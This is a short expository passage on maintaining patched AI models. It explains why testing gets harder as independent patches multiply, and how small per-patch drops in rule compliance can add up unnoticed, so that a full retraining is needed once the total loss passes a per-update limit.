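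Testing also becomes harder. If a developer can switch ten patches on or off independently, there are 1,024 possible combinations and 45 pairs that might interfere. The developer can instead offer only a few fixed combinations and test each in full.

Small losses are easier to overlook than such conflicts. If each patch lowers compliance with a retained rule by half a point, each passes a one-point limit, but ten patches lower compliance by five points. The developer should therefore compare each newly patched model with both the previous version and the last fully retrained model. Once the total loss since the last full retraining exceeds the limit for a single update, the developer should retrain, even if no single patch has failed.
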